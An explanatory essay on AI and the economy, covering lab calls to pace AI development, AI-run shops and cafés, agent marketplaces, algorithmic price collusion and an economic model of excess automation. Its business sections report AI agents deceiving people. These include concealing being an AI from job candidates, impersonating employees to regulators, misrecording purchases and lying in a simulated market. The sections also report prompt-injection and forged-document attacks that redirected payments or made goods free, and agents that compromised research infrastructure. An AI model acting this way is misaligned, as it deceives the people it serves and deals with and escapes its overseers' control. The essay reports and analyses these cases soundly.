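Automating AI development could affect everyone's job, not just those of AI researchers, because so many products now depend on a few general-purpose models. A better base model can improve a call centre's chatbot, a hospital's diagnostic system and a programmer's agent within the same month. If AI researchers produce such models twice as fast, each trade has half as long to adjust to one model before the next arrives.

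A large retailer can pay engineers to connect an AI customer service agent to its records and payment system, but a shop with six employees usually cannot afford to. If programming agents can build such connections for a few hundred dollars, automation becomes worthwhile in thousands of small firms whose tasks the underlying model could already do.

OpenAI's *The work now within reach* presents this as an opportunity for the company's customers. It argues that more capable models make more work worth doing, such as fixing a process that once took too much of a specialist's time. This growth in demand protects jobs only if people do the additional work.

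The same human bottlenecks limit AI research. If agents do half of the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the total time falls to 55%, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agents needed no time, it would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power may also limit progress.

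*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* names experiments in the physical world as another possible limit and warns that there may be others no one has encountered yet. It identifies poor performance on open-ended research as one of agents' current weaknesses, but leaves open whether progress depends on fixing it. METR, by contrast, found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

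Faster AI research would not remove every obstacle to automation in other fields. A better model does not change the law that requires a physician to interpret a mammogram, and robotaxi fleets still have to be built. Office work would probably change first, because it needs neither new machines nor a licence.

Automated research could also end the multipolar scenario. If one laboratory's agents made its next model much better, and that model widened the lead again, the laboratory might get far ahead of its rivals. For now, several companies are automating their research at the same time.

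### Laboratories that want a slowdown but not alone

Many people who build these systems think the work may become too fast to control. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Within a week it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

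The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be available if a slowdown became necessary. They would presumably include ways to verify that a rival or another country had kept its side of an agreement.

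The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to SmarterX. Both companies issued statements of support. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and had called at the same time for a globally coordinated way to pause.

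In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Pachocki also asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he did so the same weekend OpenAI published its September account of how it was speeding up its research.

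In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out what a law might contain. Companies with the most advanced models would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

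The waiting period targets the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. It would also be a long delay at the current pace, since 90 days is most of the 3.6 months METR's time horizons take to double.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies gaining control of the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, but they could be a heavy burden for a new one. The objection applies less to the waiting period, which would mostly delay the companies with the strongest models and could even help weaker rivals catch up.

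Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race. But a laboratory that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and staff, and the others may build the dangerous system anyway. Each is better off continuing to race no matter what its rivals do, so an executive can sincerely want a slowdown and still order the next training run.

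A company with no wish to slow down might still publicly support joint restraint, because its support commits it to nothing while no rule exists. Support for a specific law that would restrict the company, such as a compulsory wait, is better evidence of sincerity.

In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI on its own paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Companies can therefore act alone when the danger is immediate and the interruption is short.

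A partial restriction may not slow the whole field. In August OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on a model called Astra, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If one company can redirect its computers this quickly, rivals would probably be as quick to take on customers and staff that a slower competitor gave up. An American law could prevent this among American laboratories, but it would not bind those in China.

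## AI systems that run businesses and deal with one another

The agents that write code or answer customers work inside companies that people manage. If people are to contribute little to the economy, AI systems must also run businesses, which means deciding what to buy, what to charge and whom to hire. They would have to trade with AI systems that work for someone else, too. Several experiments since 2025 have tested these abilities, some with real money.

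### Project Vend: Claude as a shopkeeper

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic instructed the model to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers on the office messaging system. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety. Andon's staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling the model, also acted as the wholesalers.

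A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The shop's full history would not have fitted, so Claude had to keep notes and consult them.

Claude quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. It also refused requests for dangerous goods. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold a batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claude said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

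For about a day the model also claimed to be a person. It wrote that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out what triggered this.

The company concluded that it would not hire Claude to run a vending business. It still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, because better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures, and because a firm might accept an AI manager that was no better than a human if it cost less.

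### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic tested this in a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, described in its second *Project Vend* report (2025). The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering anything. It also had to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer. Prices rose, promised delivery times got longer, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The business added machines in New York and London.

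The models, tools and instructions all changed in the same months, and customers had grown tired of pestering the shop for discounts, so the results cannot show how much each factor contributed. Anthropic counted the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. If that is right, poor organisation caused some of the first phase's problems, and a company can correct that without waiting for a better model.

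Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which could set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the full value of a sale. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, and the chief executive had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct in the shopkeeper. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, did better, perhaps because its work was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's.

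The agents handled honest customers well but devious ones badly. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters attack the system. They produced a forged document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's authority and all profit-making sales. The chief executive accepted it and everything became free, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted on the discussion site Hacker News. A human manager would probably have called a board member.

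### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses alone, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. Eight months later, the company gave agents two larger businesses to run.

Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and a starting budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural, advertised for staff and interviewed candidates by phone. It did not tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The two full-time workers it hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports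 in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

By September, $60,000 of the budget was left. Sales were far below the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects reports from two publications that sent journalists to the shop. One journalist found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a soda, he had to pick up a telephone and order from Luna, which misheard the brand name Olipop as "lollipop". If the shop keeps spending $8,000 a month, its money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. Some of the early spending probably went on opening costs, so the money may last longer.

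Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said AI agents run real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes an agent that makes dozens of decisions a day but takes broken tools and uncertain strategy to a "Board". One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He ignores some of Luna's instructions, such as a request to check the back room when that would leave the sales floor empty. He also called Luna a "decent manager" and said it was flexible about time off.

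Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting a policy it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Recommending a dismissal is still a manager's task that few people expected software to perform. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

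The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, as Landymore (2026) describes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona did worse at the daily ordering. The café had too much bread on some days and none on others, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window.

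*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how its AI, Mona, bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. More seriously, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

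The Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona took about $4,700 in its first two weeks, but its total sales had reached only $5,700 by the middle of May, when over $16,000 of its budget was gone. In November it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and the tokens Mona used often cost as much as the day's sales or more, as Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

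These losses are weaker evidence against AI managers than they seem. If each purchase is worth $8, ten purchases a day bring in $80, which would not pay a human manager either. An agent that uses $80 of tokens could still cost less than a person, even though the café could afford neither. Nobody ran a similar café on a similar street with a human manager, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from bad management and how much from a bad location or heavy competition. The ordering mistakes, however, are clearly the agent's.

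Petersson thinks agents do best with one simple business. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent purchase requests to another Andon agent. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson nevertheless estimated that AI is ready to run a vending machine company now, and could run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He has a commercial interest in such forecasts, because in September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a system meant to let agents run any company. But the company's main business is testing models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, so a shop that fails in an instructive way is nearly as useful to it as a profitable one.

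### Agents on both sides of the sale

A company run by an agent would often buy from and sell to other agents. Anthropic tested such a market among its employees in December 2025 and described it in *Project Deal* (2026). In short interviews, 69 volunteers told Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how to negotiate. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. They agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000, including a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, and the volunteers then met to exchange the goods.

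Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others had one based on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

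The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for the others, on a scale where 4 was the fair midpoint. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. If this holds outside an office of volunteers, a small firm that can afford only a cheap model could lose a little on every transaction with a large firm that has a better one, without noticing the loss in any single deal.

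*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a larger test built by Microsoft, simulated a market for Mexican restaurants and building contractors with invented customers and businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It is not told which businesses qualify or what they charge, and the businesses' agents are not told the customer's budget. Agents can search, send and collect messages, make formal offers, and pay. Because the researchers wrote the data, they knew the best possible match for every customer and could measure how close the agents came.

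With ideal search results, the best models came close to that optimum, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. This bias would hurt any business that has a person approve its quotes. Drexler thought people could keep the decisions where speed does not matter, but there would be fewer of those in a market full of buying agents that tend to take the first offer.

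The researchers also had some businesses cheat by using false credentials, false claims of popularity or instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. When GPT-4o was the customer's agent, the hidden instructions diverted all payments to the cheating business. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but resistance to fraud varied widely between models that companies were selling at the same time.

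AI systems may not need to be dishonest to succeed in business. Andon Labs runs a simulated vending market in which AI models compete. *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, from the news tracker Distill Intelligence, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.7 there without deception, while Opus models lied.

### Few suppliers and shared errors

The shop, the café and the agents in Project Deal have different owners and jobs, but all of them run on models from Anthropic or Google. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of business spending on access to language models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking of the three deserves some caution. The three companies do compete hard, and by the same estimates OpenAI's share fell from half to 27% in two years.

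Products that run on the same model can fail together. They all stop if the supplier's computers go down, and they all change on the same day if the supplier changes the model. A message that tricks one copy into giving a refund will probably trick the others, so a fraudster can use it on many shops. Anthropic warned after the first phase of Project Vend that odd behaviour could have cascading effects if agents based on similar models go wrong for similar reasons.

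Suppose 1,000 shops use AI to set prices, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error each day. If the errors are independent, about 10 shops fail each day, rarely more than 20, and the other shops can serve their customers. If all the errors have one common cause, no shop fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. Both cases average 10 failures a day, but only errors with a common cause can empty shelves across a whole city.

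Models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers gives less protection than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes across companies. One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text.

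This weakens the common safeguard of having one AI system check another. If two systems each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing. Project Vend's chief executive was a poor check of this kind. However, test questions are a narrow measure, and agents in real businesses have different instructions, records and tools, which should make their errors less alike.

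None of this makes the copies a single agent. In the version of Project Deal with only Opus agents, the same model represented both the buyer and the seller in every sale, and each copy tried to get a better price for its own client. A thousand shops that make the same pricing error share a fault, like a thousand boilers with the same defective valve. The danger would be different if copies began to recognise one another and favour each other over the people they worked for.

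### Prices that rise without an agreement

Separate systems can also learn to act together without sharing a model. Pricing is the best-studied case. Suppose two petrol stations can each charge $7 or $9, and both earn more if both charge $9. A station that cuts its price to $7 wins extra customers until its rival cuts too, after which both earn less. If the rival always responds within minutes, the station gains almost nothing from the cut. A program that adjusts prices by trial and error may learn to stay at $9, without any communication between the stations.

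In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price. When one program undercut the other, the other punished it with lower prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, too many for most real markets.

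Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave competing pricing agents built on language models the history of the market and told them to seek long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, but the agents settled on high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed prices substantially. Some agents wrote in their plans about avoiding price wars.

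Both experiments used simulated markets with very few sellers. Evidence from real markets is harder to get because companies do not announce what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used price patterns to infer when German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs had stopped competing. Competition law offers limited protection because, in the United States and many other countries, it mainly forbids agreements, which these programs do not make.

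Collusion of this kind is evidence against the idea that many separate AI systems will automatically keep one another in check. It is still far from unified control, because the two stations have only settled on the same profitable strategy, and either would abandon it if it became unprofitable.

### Rules for a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. Drexler's collection of services was general in the same sense, but he mostly saw it as the safer alternative to a single powerful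 agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry that developers who test each agent separately will miss what the group can do.

They therefore propose rules for the market as well as for its members. Agents would trade inside a controlled economy with limited connections to the outside, so that a failure could not spread freely. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legally responsible owner, and would build a reputation that determined what others trusted it to do. Agents that imposed costs on others would pay for them, much as a factory might pay a pollution tax. Tamper-proof records would let investigators reconstruct what had happened, and automatic circuit breakers would halt trading when activity became abnormal, like those stock exchanges use in a crash. Overseers would look for tightly connected groups of agents whose joint abilities were growing unusually fast.

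Several of these rules address problems that have already appeared in the experiments. A secure identity would have made it harder for Mona to write to regulators as an employee, or for a forged board document to shut down a shop's sales. Circuit breakers could limit the damage when a thousand shops make the same error at once. Neither would do much about quiet collusion, because prices look stable when two petrol stations both charge $9.

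No one has tested the proposal in a real market. Its hardest requirement to meet may be the closed border. Bansal and colleagues designed their marketplace so that any agent could find and contact any other, because open access lets more businesses compete for each customer. Companies would also have a commercial reason to stay outside the controlled economy if its checks slowed trading. As long as buying agents tend to buy from the first seller to answer, a seller that waits for clearance will lose orders to one that does not, unless the rules apply to both.

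## A model of why competing firms replace more workers than suits them

Competition can push firms to automate more than is good for them, even when their AI systems work perfectly. A firm that replaces workers saves their wages, but those workers then spend less, including at the firm's rivals. The rivals' lost sales are a demand externality, a cost that one firm causes and others bear.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Every firm in the model knows how layoffs will affect spending, yet they all automate past the point where their profits would be highest.

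### What each firm decides

The model has N identical firms in one industry, each with the same number of positions. In each position, one worker does one task. Each firm chooses its automation rate, α, which is the share of positions it gives to AI and therefore the share of its workers it lays off. The firm's output is the same at any α.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one position | 1 |
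| c | Cost of having AI do the same task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating a position | 0.7 |
| k | Integration cost: how steeply the cost of fitting in AI rises | 1 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending the industry loses per automated position | 0.35 |

The example values are illustrative, not estimated from data. A worker who earned 1 and gets back 0.3 loses 0.7 of income. Half of that would have gone to the industry, so the industry loses 0.35.

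Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to hand over. Compared with a world where nobody automates, a firm's profit per position changes by

sα − ℓ × (average α of all firms) − ½kα².

Suppose a firm automates slightly more. It saves s on each additional position and pays kα to integrate the AI. The industry loses ℓ of spending, but all the firms sell the same product at one market price, so the loss lowers the price for everyone and each firm bears only 1/N of it. With ten firms, a layoff that costs the industry 0.35 costs the employer 0.035 and its nine rivals 0.315 between them. The firm therefore goes on automating until s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, which gives

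α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss, and the best rate would be

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

If either formula gives a result below 0, the rate is 0%, and if the result is above 1, the rate is 100%. The first formula does not include the rivals' rates, because their layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount whatever that firm does. The firm's best choice is therefore the same regardless of what its rivals choose, which makes it a dominant strategy. Even if firms foresee the harm, this gives none of them a reason to replace fewer workers.

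| Number of firms | Automation rate | Profit gain per position | Workers' income per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, or all firms deciding together | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| Two | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| Ten | 66.5% | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

When very many firms compete, the lost sales and integration costs use up the entire saving. The firms replace 70% of their workers and earn no more than before. Workers' income, including benefits and pay from new jobs, falls by about half.

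Both groups do better at 35%, which is the best rate for the firms, but workers would prefer no automation. In this example, a planner who gave workers' income a weight of one-third and profits two-thirds would allow no automation.

### Better AI, lower wages and new competitors

Cheaper AI raises the saving, s, and both automation rates rise by the same amount, so the excess does not change. As integration gets easier and k falls from 1, the gap between ten competing firms and the joint optimum first widens from 31.5 to about 47 percentage points, because the competing firms reach full automation sooner. The gap then narrows and disappears at k = 0.35, where full automation also gives the highest joint profit. The model therefore describes a race to automate that reduces firms' profits while AI is useful but hard to integrate. It does not show that firms would regret replacing everyone once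 integration is easy, although workers would still lose.

AI may also produce more per task than a person does. A firm that automates more than its rivals then wins market share from them. When all firms do this, their shares stay the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. Suppose AI produces 20% more per task and each firm's revenue per position equals the old wage. Ten firms would then automate about 82% of positions, and each would earn 0.05 less per position than if none had automated. Prices also fall and each dollar buys more, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not conclude that better AI makes society poorer.

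Falling wages restrain automation somewhat. If layoffs pushed the wage from 1 to 0.5 while AI still cost 0.3, firms in a market with very many competitors would automate 20% of positions, although 2.5% would be best for them jointly. That gap is half its original size. But in a market of ten firms, automation would stop altogether only if the wage fell to about 0.31, almost the price of the AI, and the workers who had kept their jobs would then be poor too.

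Low profits could also drive some firms out of the industry. This would reduce excess automation only if very few firms remained, since even two firms automate far more than one. New competitors make the excess worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales lost when it replaces workers.

### Why a tax works in the model

The direct remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge on each automated position equal to the harm it does to other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With ten firms the tax is 0.315, and each firm chooses to automate (0.7 − 0.315 − 0.035)/1 = 35% of its positions.

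Firms might not welcome the tax. At 35% automation they pay about 0.11 in tax per position, more than the 0.061 they gain, so they end up worse off than if nobody had automated. They receive the full 0.061 only if the government refunds the tax to them, which leaves none of the revenue for displaced workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on those workers. Retraining or income support raises η, which shrinks the externality and lowers the tax needed later.

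A universal basic income paid from general revenue goes to everyone, employed or not, so it raises a firm's sales by the same amount at every automation rate and does not change which rate is most profitable. Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs, by contrast, raise η and reduce the excess. The writer Scott Santens supports the automation tax but disagrees with the paper about basic income. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026), he proposes letting firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for instance through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay.

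A tax on profits also leaves the choice unchanged. If the government takes 30% of profit, the automation rate that was most profitable before tax is still the most profitable afterwards.

Profit-sharing reduces automation slightly. If ten firms gave all their profits to workers, who would spend half of that money in the industry, the automation rate would fall from 66.5% to 63.6%. No firm would volunteer, because only 5 cents of each dollar it gave away would come back to it as sales.

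Voluntary agreements fail because each firm profits by breaking them. Suppose ten firms promise to stop automating at 35%. A firm that secretly automates 66.5% raises its gain from 0.061 to 0.111 per position and costs each of the others only 0.011. Rivals cannot easily see how much work another firm has automated, so they may never detect the breach.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in their March 2026 abstract that only an automation tax could correct the problem. By August, when Ganz (2026) quoted the abstract in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, they had dropped "only". The weaker claim is easier to defend, since a legal cap of 35% would have the same effect in a model with identical firms. Ganz sees the result as a restatement, in modern notation, of Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which competition forces each firm into choices that make sense for it but damage the system all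 firms depend on.

### Owners' spending, cheaper goods and new industries

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. Relaxing this assumption changes little. If owners spent half of their profits on them, ten firms would automate 63.6%, the same as under full profit-sharing, while the joint optimum would still be 35%. Each firm would still pass most of the lost sales on to its rivals.

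A bigger problem is that the model overstates the total loss from automation. Output is fixed, so when spending falls, the price falls until all the goods are sold. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in money, which counts the lower price as a loss to firms but not as a gain to buyers. Suppose customers from outside the industry spend 1 per position. Total spending per position is then 1.50 with no automation and 1.27 when ten firms automate 66.5% of positions. The price is about 16% lower, so a worker who has kept the old wage can buy 18% more. A worker whose income has fallen by 70% is still much worse off.

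*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a post on the economist Brian Albrecht's website, also argues mainly from falling prices. It responds to a Citrini Research scenario in which layoffs reduce spending and lower spending causes more layoffs, with "no natural brake". The post argues that prices are the brake, because when supply grows, prices fall and people buy more. It adds that GDP cannot rise while every component of spending falls.

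These are good arguments against a forecast of total collapse. They are weaker against *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which layoffs reduce firms' revenue by lowering prices. However, the model rules out one escape from this loss of revenue, because its customers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry and so never spend more there when prices fall.

The forum writer cousin_it (2026) argues in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* that AI companies could grow by buying energy and goods from one another, without any people involved. This is close to Critch's production web. In the model, it would mean a low λ. If workers spent only 10% of their income in the industry, the joint optimum would be 63%, and very many firms would still choose 70%. The externality nearly vanishes because the workers who lose their jobs bought little from the industry, so the layoffs hurt firms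 less.

New industries enter the model only through η. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1, layoffs would increase spending, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past had large and lasting drops in earnings. They also argue that a model of several industries would show more harm, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in the rest. But customers who pay less for one product can spend the difference on others, so the sign of the total effect is uncertain.

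Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, modelled a whole economy in which prices and wages adjust and owners spend part of their income. In this model, automation lowers consumption if a few people own the gains, low-skilled workers struggle to move into skilled work, and much existing equipment becomes obsolete. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger, ownership is broader and less equipment becomes obsolete. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases, but relies on rough indicators to do so and assumes several of the model's main values.

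Output can also grow rapidly while many people are out of work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, presents three scenarios. In the most extreme, American GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, although nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Such growth would rule out a general collapse in demand, but competing firms could still automate beyond what is best for them as a group.

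Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing their model by looking at profits during mass layoffs. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so falling profits would be evidence for the externality they describe, especially in industries with many small firms and very capable AI. They acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale needed for this test.

### Two stable outcomes instead of one

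In *The Reverse Big Push*, a direct reply to this model, Banerjee and Wang (2026) accept that layoffs reduce other firms' sales but reject the conclusion that every firm automates regardless. They consider local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can keep a full team to work with the AI or give much of the team's work to it. A full team makes the service worth more to clients, but the firm must pay the team's salaries even when business is slow.

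A hypothetical design studio with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and its payroll is $400,000. If it automates, its payroll falls to $200,000, but it keeps only 70 cents of each dollar. The full team is more profitable when sales exceed $1 million.

Now suppose that workers spend half their pay at local firms. If every firm keeps its team, each sells $1.05 million and earns $545,000, which is $10,000 more than it would earn by automating alone. If every firm automates, sales drop to $950,000 and each earns $465,000. If one firm then rebuilt its team, it would earn $10,000 less. Both outcomes are stable, although every firm prefers the first.

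The two papers differ over whether the value of keeping staff depends on how much a firm sells. In *The AI Layoff Trap* it does not, so firms are always tempted to automate. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a busy market makes staff more valuable, so firms that expect others to keep their teams will keep their own. This result holds only if workers noticeably improve the service and spend much of their pay nearby. Those conditions fit a city's architects better than a call centre serving customers abroad.

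It also changes the remedy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model requires a tax for as long as displaced workers remain worse off. Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams, which costs the government nothing and ends once the teams are back. California already has a similar scheme, in which carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payment has to start before too many teams are gone, because rebuilding a team means recruiting and training people. If too few teams survive, the benefit of rebuilding no longer covers that cost, and the best policy is to let automation continue.

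The papers also differ on ownership. Spending by owners reduces over-automation in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but local ownership can widen the range of conditions under which Banerjee and Wang's trap occurs. Automated firms send more of each sales dollar to a distant AI supplier, and that money leaves the region whoever owns the firm.

### Other explanations for excessive automation

In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue that firms automate too much because they ignore the hardship of displaced workers, who need time to move into new work and some of whom cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A monopolist would ignore this hardship too, whereas the externality in *The AI Layoff Trap* disappears when there is only one firm. That externality would also remain even if everyone could borrow freely, so better loans for unemployed workers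 would do more to solve the problem in *Inefficient Automation* than the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas base their model on Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's work on tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" automation, which is good enough to displace workers but not to raise productivity much. More capable AI could ease that problem, but it makes the race between competing firms worse. Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe forces that restore demand for labour, including lower wages and new tasks for people.

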